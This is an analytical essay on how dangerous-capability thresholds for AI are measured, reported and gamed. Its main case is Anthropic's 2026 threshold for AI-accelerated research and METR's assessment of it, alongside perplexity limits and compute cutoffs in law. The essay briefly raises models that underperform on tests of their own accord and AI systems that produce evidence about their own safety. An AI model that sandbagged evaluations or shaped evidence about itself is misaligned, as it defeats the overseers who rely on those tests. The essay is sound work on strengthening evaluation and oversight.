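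Very rare harms are even harder to judge. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 attempts with one that does so half as often. After 520 clean results, someone who initially thought she was equally likely to have either model should lower her probability of having the worse one only from 50% to about 44%. One harmful output among the 520 would instead raise it to 61%. In a test of this size, getting only clean results is more informative than getting one harmful output only when the rates are above about 1 in 750. A harmful output that others can reproduce also proves that the model can produce it, which no number of clean results can disprove.

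### What more attempts can't fix

These bounds apply only to the setup the evaluator tested. After 300 failures with a basic prompt, she can conclude that the model's success rate with that prompt is below 1%, but an attacker with better software might succeed 30% of the time. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on a set of puzzle games from 62.7% to 99.9%, and nobody could have calculated that increase from the lower score. If capability elicitation was weak, more attempts with the same setup tighten the bound but don't show how often the model would succeed with a better setup.

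*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how evaluators use tests to argue that a model is unable to do something. They break a threat down into capabilities, define tasks that measure them, run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model has the capability. A gap in any of these stages weakens the conclusion. Evaluators can occasionally rule out a capability without tests. For example, anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, can say with confidence that it can't process audio, but few dangerous capabilities are this easy to exclude.

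Models also change after testing, because users connect them to new tools. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes this point too, using GPT-2 as an example. GPT-2 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but developers can't easily rule out that later additions will make a tested system dangerous, so arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe need a large margin of safety. The paper rates such arguments as potentially strong today but weak for the future, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

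Tests can also fall behind the models. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) is a mathematical study of evaluators who can report only the dangers they have detected. In one scenario, the detection rate drops to 0.1 above a certain level of capability, perhaps because nobody had the resources to design harder tests. Above that level, the evaluators' estimate falls further and further below the true capability. When they do detect that a model has crossed the danger threshold, they do so late.

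### "Cannot rule out"

In the invented hacking test, the threshold is 12 of 20 tasks, or 60%. Suppose the evaluator calls a model "below" only if its whole 95% interval lies under 60%, and "above" only if the whole interval lies over 60%. A model that solves 7 tasks or fewer is then below, and one that solves 17 or more is above. Scores from 8 to 16 support neither verdict, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model that solved 13 has a success rate above 60% on such tasks.

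A developer facing that result can treat the model as safe until someone proves otherwise, or add safeguards until someone shows that they are unnecessary. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a capability has usually chosen the second, precautionary course. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3. It had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High capability in biology, also without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

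Precaution made sense in both cases, but "cannot rule out" doesn't show how good the evidence is. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate. A model that fails all 10 of its attempts could still have a true success rate above 20%, and so could a model that succeeds in 190 of 1,000 attempts, whose interval runs from about 17% to 21%. The obvious next step for the first model is more testing. The second is so close to the threshold that more testing would hardly matter, and the developer should start building safeguards.

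### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

The best documented case of evidence close to a threshold concerns the rate of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold for accelerated research in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the speedup must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

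Acceleration had become a separate concern by then. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely. METR also asked for evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company also said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The private version, which Anthropic gave to METR, was much less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that version's central estimate as just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

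METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its November 5 review, METR judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed what it called an early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

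An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. The public statement was consistent with the estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold. Readers would naturally have assumed that the gap was large enough for Anthropic to have some warning before reaching the threshold.

### METR's October assessment

On the same day, METR published a second document about how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR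 did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate was that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after that date. An increase from 15 points a year to 28.5, for example, would be a speed-up of that size. The estimate depended on how METR did the analysis.

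| Speed-up | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis of the index |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% interval around that estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates under other assumptions |
| 1.4 | The analysis with models from all developers |
| About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | METR's overall judgment, including evidence the public can't see |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the interval leaves out the choice of models, and that changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.5 or 2.5.

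In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) also stresses that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Nobody knows how well it applies to messier work. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case its recent gains look too large, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

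Mowshowitz notes that adding the latest internal models also raised the estimate of Anthropic's recent progress, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9. The internal models made a lasting change of pace look more likely, whereas the results from public models alone could have been explained by a single jump due to one exceptional model. That is a good reason to include unreleased models in such an assessment, although outsiders can't test them.

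The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, so the number 2 refers to slightly different quantities in the two documents. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If its fastest sustained rate had been 20% above METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 by METR's measure would be about 1.6 by the policy's.

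### Was AI the cause?

The second condition concerns why progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. It described that figure as a guess with substantial uncertainty.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, proposed another cause for the faster improvement in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't double until late 2025, and that could simply be the same training method arriving later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier doubling to AI agents,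 which weren't good enough at the time.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, had also found that progress sped up with reasoning models. On three of its four measures, the scores of reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. But several other curves fitted any single measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

The rival explanation fits the timing and the lower figure for all developers. It doesn't refute METR's judgment about October 2026, which rested partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version, so readers can't weigh the two against each other. This matters less for the verdict than it seems, because the policy requires only that AI is a *plausible* cause. A stricter rule that counted only AI's contribution would have given a different answer. If 80% of the extra progress came from AI,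 AI alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7 ($1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$), short of a doubling.

A twofold speed-up also sounds modest next to the figure from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that the two figures may be compatible, because progress depends on training compute as well as better methods. If compute contributed half of past progress and kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding new methods, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of improvement requires nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because each new improvement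 takes more work to find than the last.

Cotra acknowledges that the weights in this calculation are uncertain. The calculation still shows that "AI makes us 12 times faster" and "AI has doubled our progress" could describe the same laboratory. A threshold of 2 therefore means little unless the developer specifies what has to double.

### From "not yet" to "met"

In November, Anthropic said in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR then published its two documents on November 5. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version, wrote that the threshold appeared to have already been crossed.

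On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, it amended its prospectus again and announced that it had determined the threshold was met. Its stated reasons, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), were "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than anything it had observed in current models.

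As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by counting progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. This wording helps by letting the company act before the acceleration has fully arrived, but it also makes the date of the verdict largely a matter of judgment. Anthropic could arguably have said "met" in August on the strength of its forecasts, and an outsider can't tell which new fact changed the answer. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, still lists the July version as current.

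Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with much of METR's assessment. He confirmed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

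METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

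Access to all the evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Still, the public can check only part of the argument. Someone who reanalyses the index and gets 1.4 has not shown that METR's answer of "about two" is wrong, because that answer also depends on data they have never seen. Although METR surely did not intend it, the redactions therefore shield its conclusion from criticism as well as protecting Anthropic's secrets.

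### "Below", "about two" and an interval

Between August and November, readers could have met the evidence in any of these forms.

| Form | Statement | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Not yet by a factor of 2 | The threshold is still some way off |
| Rounded number | About two | Anthropic is at the threshold and could be on either side |
| Exact number | 1.97 or 1.9 | Anthropic is just below, if the digits mean anything |
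| Interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Anthropic may be well past the threshold or well short of it |
| Range of analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Much depends on how one does the analysis |

"About two" is the best short version. It is vaguer than 1.97 but gives a more accurate impression, because the extra digits put the estimate on one side of the threshold when the evidence can't show which side is right. The digits lost in rounding were mostly noise. However, "about two" doesn't convey that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3, which is a large difference for anyone planning how much time remains.

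METR's main analysis gave fairly clear evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes the old pace. The interval also contains 2, so the speed-up could have been on either side of the threshold, but nothing special happens to research at exactly 2. A reader who sees that the interval contains 2 may wrongly decide that the evidence is inconclusive and that nothing need happen.

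Shorter reports left out much of this. The summary of the story by AP (2026) stated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. The word "around" conveyed some of the uncertainty, but the summary omitted the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### Leaving a margin

One way to handle uncertain evidence is to act well before the point of real danger. The European Commission's code calls for such a margin, and Anthropic's threshold seems meant to provide one, since METR could consider it crossed and still judge the risk low.

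A company can use the evidence to decide how wide a margin to leave. The upper end of METR's interval, 2.8, is about 1.5 times the estimate of 1.9. If later estimates were equally uncertain, a company that wanted to be confident its true speed-up was under 2 would have to act when its estimate reached about 1.4. By that standard, Anthropic would have acted before METR finished its work. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before his November article, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

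A margin moves the threshold but doesn't make it easier to tell which side of it a company is on. A company with an estimate of 1.38 can argue that it is below 1.4, just as one with 1.97 can argue that it is below 2. But the argument happens while there is still time to prepare, and a mistake does less harm. The drawback is that some companies will add safeguards too early. A margin also has to allow for progress between assessments, which statistical uncertainty doesn't include. METR's work took eleven weeks, and a company whose models are improving at twice the usual pace can make a lot of progress in that time.

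### Duties for the uncertain zone

Another approach is to give uncertain results their own verdict and rules. With METR's relative uncertainty, an estimate would have to exceed about 2.5 for anyone to be confident that the true speed-up was above 2. The grey zone would then run from about 1.4 to 2.5. All of METR's central estimates and the 1.97 from August would fall inside it. The verdict would have been "in the grey zone" throughout the summer and autumn, so the company would have had no change to explain in November.

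This only helps if a developer in the grey zone has duties. It might have to publish its estimate and range, give outside reviewers access within a month, and start building the safeguards that crossing the threshold would require. OpenAI took some of these steps in August, when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra and announced this before it had a final answer.

The sequential test also has a grey zone, between its two stopping points, where the evaluator must keep testing. For a single capability that usually works, because she can run another hundred attempts by the end of the week. A threshold for how much AI accelerates research is harder to test, because a year of research can't be repeated that way. Estimates of acceleration improve only as new models arrive, and by then the pace may have changed again. Since a company could otherwise remain "uncertain"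 for as long as its evidence stayed poor, a grey zone for this kind of threshold needs a time limit, after which the developer treats the model or the research programme as having crossed it.

### Stating the probability of having crossed

A developer could also publish the probability that the true figure is above the threshold. If we take the 1.9 from METR's main analysis as the median, and assume that values above it follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale that fits the interval, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is roughly 40%. METR's overall judgment of "about two" suggests a probability closer to 50%.

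Either figure is more useful for a decision than "not yet". By the earlier rule for weighing a miss against a needless restriction, a company that sees a 40% chance of a crossing should act unless needless safeguards would do more than two thirds as much harm as a missed crossing. It is hard to believe that they would when the threshold is meant to warn of AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 would reverse a yes-or-no verdict, but it barely changes this calculation.

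The probability depends heavily on the analysis, though. With the estimate of 1.4 for all developers and the same relative uncertainty, the chance of exceeding 2 would be only about 4%. Under some of METR's alternative analyses, it would be close to 100%. To publish one figure, someone has to decide how much weight each analysis deserves. The forecast also can't be scored, because nobody will ever observe the true speed-up.

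Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, so a range of their estimates would be more honest than a single company figure. Publishing the range need not expose trade secrets. Anthropic removed evidence that might help its competitors, but they would learn almost nothing from a figure such as 40%. METR and Anthropic had both seen the hidden data, and each could have stated its own probability in a sentence. Readers still could not have checked the evidence, but they could have seen how far apart the two probabilities were.

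## How are thresholds gamed, and does finer reporting prevent it?

When a result is close to a threshold, small choices about testing can decide the verdict, and the developer usually makes those choices. In the invented hacking test, a model that solves 11 of 20 tasks brings no new duties, while one that solves 12 can be released only to vetted customers. Lowering the result from 12 to 11 could be worth a great deal of money to the developer, while lowering it from 9 to 8 would be worth nothing. Developers who try to influence results will therefore focus on those near the threshold.

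### Schools and economics journals

The US law No Child Left Behind, in force from 2002, judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a pass mark. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared Chicago pupils who took a test after it began to count under the law with pupils who had taken the same test before. Reading and maths scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. The same thing had happened after a similar local reform in 1996. Teachers seem to have shifted their attention to pupils near the pass mark. The gains in the middle were real, and nobody had to falsify anything, but children with little chance of passing lost out and the pass rate didn't show it.

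Researchers face a cutoff too, because many journals treat a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. For *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) collected about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals and found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. Journals' preference for significant results can't fully explain that pattern. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that 10% to 20% of the results just below 0.05 should have been above it, and think researchers got them below it by choosing among several possible analyses.

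### Looking for a pile-up

An analyst can check for this kind of gaming by counting the results in a narrow band on each side of the cutoff. If nobody is manipulating the results, the two counts should be about equal, because nothing real changes at exactly 0.05 or at 12 tasks. With 20 results across the two bands, chance alone would put 15 or more on the favoured side only about 2% of the time. In 2008, the economist Justin McCrary published a more refined version, which fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side and tests for a jump between the curves at the cutoff.

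The method needs many results. Suppose a quarter of the developers who would have landed just above a threshold manage to land just below it. An analyst would need nearly 100 results close to the threshold to have an 80% chance of noticing. Only about a dozen developers have published safety frameworks, and most of their thresholds aren't numerical. So nobody can currently test for a pile-up in AI verdicts, and the fact that none has been recorded is not evidence that thresholds aren't being gamed. A single near miss doesn't prove gaming either, since some honest results will land near the threshold.

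Even a clear cluster of values just below a threshold can have an innocent cause. A developer might train a smaller model to stay under a legal limit, which is real compliance if the smaller model is less dangerous.

### Ways to shift a verdict

The easiest method is to put less effort into capability elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which lets a model reason in writing before it answers. Another was best-of-N, which keeps the best of several attempts. With ten independent attempts, best-of-N can raise a 20% success rate to about 89%. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely, and it disclosed the lapse itself. The episode proves that the tests were weaker than they should have been. It doesn't suggest that anyone wanted a low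 score. (A model may also underperform of its own accord, whatever its developer wants.)

A developer can also choose among tests. A model whose true success rate is 65% will score 11 or lower on about 24% of 20-task tests by chance. If its developer runs three such tests and publishes only the lowest score, the chance of a "below" verdict rises to 56%, or 74% with five tests, even though the published score is genuine. The 2024 review records a milder case, in which Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy without first amending the policy. Anthropic believed the new tasks were a stronger test and may well have been right, but outsiders would have needed results for both sets to check.

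The choice of baseline matters whenever a threshold refers to how much a model *adds*. Suppose the limit is 20 extra percentage points of success in making a weapon. Teams succeed 10% of the time without AI, and three successive models raise that to 25%, 40% and 55%. Each model adds only 15 points over its predecessor, so none crosses the limit if that is the comparison, but the second model adds 30 points over no AI and would cross it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) guards against this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

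Vague or narrow wording lets a developer present results more favorably without changing the tests. For example, Anthropic said "not yet by a factor of 2" in August, but the private report that Brinsa describes was less reassuring. The documents don't show why the two differed.

The remaining way to game a threshold is to revise it. Such revisions are unusually well documented because Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a list of changes.

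### Anthropic's revisions in 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since September 2023, including five times in 2026. The February rewrite changed what a threshold does. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In the current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Its stated reason is that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

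In the February version of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated research included AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress. It described this on its web page as a clarification that didn't significantly change the substance, but wrote in the policy's changelog that the revision involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent.

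A company that had adopted the productivity reading would have crossed the threshold much earlier, since doubling a laboratory's pace might take about ten times as much research labour, by Cotra's rough calculation. Anthropic illustrates its own reading with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 81 times.

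In July Anthropic revised the same threshold again, to address cases where progress stays constant, or even slows, but would have been far slower without AI. For example, other sources of improvement might be running out, so that progress would fall to half its usual rate without AI. If AI kept progress at its usual rate, the pace would be double what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic decided that such cases wouldn't count, because it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend gives less reason to expect acceleration. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

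That reasoning is coherent, but it leaves out a second danger. When AI systems do most of the research, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety, a risk noted in the policy itself. This would be true even if a laboratory's progress were steady. The timing was also awkward, because the revision took effect on July 8, a week before the date of the models that METR later judged might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

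In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the revised threshold, though it could have waited for a model that clearly crossed it. That counts against the suspicion that it changed the threshold to stay below it. But crossing the threshold no longer obliged the company to pause, so it had less to lose by admitting it. Developers seldom have much reason to game a threshold with mild consequences, though such a threshold also provides less protection.

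The May revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A March 2025 version had covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The current wording covers models that can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic's one-line explanation is that the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern".

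It's hard to say whether this raised or lowered the threshold. The new wording covers more cases in one respect, because a well-resourced team is a smaller actor than a state. But a model that greatly helps with design and not at all with dissemination could have counted as substantial help under the old wording, and may not count as replacing the specialist under the new one. The new wording gives assessors more to check and developers more grounds to argue that a model falls short. Anthropic could settle whether the threshold rose or fell by applying both wordings to the same model and publishing both verdicts.

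Some earlier revisions changed the duties attached to thresholds but not the thresholds themselves. In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which triggered further testing instead of automatic safeguards, because it had concluded that the capabilities didn't justify those safeguards. In May 2025, the same month it first released a model under its stricter security standard, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. It argued that dangerous users were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal the model. Both changes made compliance easier, but both came with a plausible reason, so the list of changes can give grounds for suspecting gaming but rarely shows whether it happened.

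### A limit on perplexity

All of those thresholds depend on words, so one might hope that a precise measurement would leave less room. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next, then over $N$ tokens

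$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

A model that gives every correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposal, under which developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 means that the typical probability of the correct token rises from 49.7% to 50.7%.

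Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes from OpenAI's data that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 onwards. Perplexity is appealing because it reflects the later improvement, which a warning system should detect. Its main defect is that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

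Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists them along with Anthropic's scores for several OpenAI models. The most obvious drawback is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

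| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o.

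Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make a model's perplexity worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

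An auditor would catch that trick immediately, but a much smaller one would also work. Suppose a developer trains its model to give a probability of one in a billion to a kind of token that makes up one in every 1,000 tokens. Each of these tokens adds about 20.7 to the total loss, which raises the average loss by about 0.02, the full width of Pachocki's window. The model predicts the other 999 tokens as well as before.

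Scores can differ even when no one is gaming them. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 910, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,690. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, so only the second appears to have passed the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could easily build a shared set of texts for all developers.

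Kaplan also worries that if a limit covers only pretraining, developers will rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The problem is the same as in the Chicago schools, because the limit would push work towards whatever it doesn't count.

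Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a cap on perplexity would not prevent. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the leading edge of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially once developers had a reason to look for gains that don't come from lower perplexity.

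Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, and their comparison seems fair: a limit on perplexity is easier to game than it looks, but harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because auditors have something definite to examine. They could read the training code and data, and retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Developers also need an accurate loss figure for their own research, so an auditor could ask for the one the engineers use.

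The precise number would still cover only half of the rule. Developers would be allowed to cross the limit after reaching a milestone in monitoring, and somebody would have to decide whether they had reached it, but Pachocki's post doesn't specify who.

Finer measurement doesn't remove the incentive to game a threshold. Models with losses of 0.701 and 0.699 are practically identical, but a hard limit at 0.70 would treat them as differently as a 12-task cutoff treats models that solve 11 and 12 tasks.

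### Compute cutoffs in law

A threshold can also stop working even if nobody tries to game it. Several laws identify the most powerful models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$. These thresholds are as precise as any in AI policy, and a company can estimate before training begins whether its model will exceed them.

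But the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps changing. Suppose better methods cut it to a third each year. A model that needs $10^{26}$ operations now would need only about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but California's definition would no longer cover it.

Capable models already seem to be falling below compute thresholds. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. California also counts later training of the same model toward its cutoff, so some may still be covered if McCandlish's figures left that training out. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to train efficiently, and nothing suggests that it was trying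 to avoid the law. A less efficiently trained model from another company could exceed the cutoff and still be less capable.

Perplexity would have captured these efficiency gains, which is why a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks it is a much better basis for limits than compute. But perplexity would have missed the gains from reinforcement learning. Lawmakers who use either measure need to check regularly whether it still picks out the models they care about. California requires a state department to review the definition each year and recommend changes.

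### What makes gaming harder

Unpublished tests stop a developer from training a model on the answers, or from teaching it to fail particular questions. They work best when an outside body holds them. If the developer holds them, it can more easily choose a convenient test, because nobody else knows what the alternatives were. An outside body could publish each test after retiring it, so that others can judge whether it was good.

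Outside assessors can also examine elicitation, which readers can't see from published scores. Their independence depends on who chooses them and who pays them. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company, or whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with it and its competitors. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but a trust that helps oversee the company must approve the choice. Reviewers must also comment on whether the redactions were justified. No contract can entirely prevent a reviewer who hopes for another invitation from softening a criticism.

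Employees are another check. Under its policy, Anthropic must give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 of its staff, and it expects them to object if the public version is misleading. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the complete version. The company narrowed access because some of the information had become too sensitive.

Publishing all results directly counters selective testing. If the developer in the earlier example has to publish all five scores, it gains nothing by choosing the lowest. The list must include abandoned tests, and should give the number of attempts, the tools and the money spent on each test, so that readers can spot weak elicitation. Finer reporting helps most here. If a model scores 11 out of 20 and its predecessor scored 10 with far less effort, readers can ask why the score rose so little. They can't do this if they are told only that the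 model is "below the threshold". Some details of biological and cyberattack tests are too dangerous to publish, but the scores usually aren't.

Fixing rules in advance could help prevent thresholds from being moved, and economists have tested a similar remedy. Brodeur and colleagues examined 15,992 results from randomised trials. Registering a trial in advance did not by itself seem to reduce the pile-up of significant results, but registering it with a detailed analysis plan did. A developer's promise to "test for dangerous capabilities" is like registration without a plan. The rule has to specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the effort and the cutoff.

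In 2024, Anthropic stopped committing to specific tests in advance and dropped a rule that evaluators should spend 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation. It explained that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This objection is serious, since a test from 2023 would be useless today. But a company can commit to tests in advance and still replace them, if it announces each new test before seeing the results and runs the old one alongside it once. Readers could then separate the effect of a better model from the effect of a different test.

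The most basic remedy is to shrink the reward for scoring just below a threshold. If all the duties begin at 12 solved tasks, hiding one can avoid all of them, but if they grow in equal steps from 7 tasks to 18, hiding one avoids only a twelfth. Developers would then have a small reason to understate any score in that range, but never a large one. Some duties can't be graded this way, because a company either releases a model's weights or doesn't, but the size of the group with access, the amount of monitoring and the frequency of tests can all increase in steps. Anthropic accepts part of this argument in its policy, which suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with milder duties attached.

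California's SB 53 adds an outside authority to what had been voluntary arrangements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify what they say. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. SB 53 lets companies choose their own capability thresholds, but the largest companies must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

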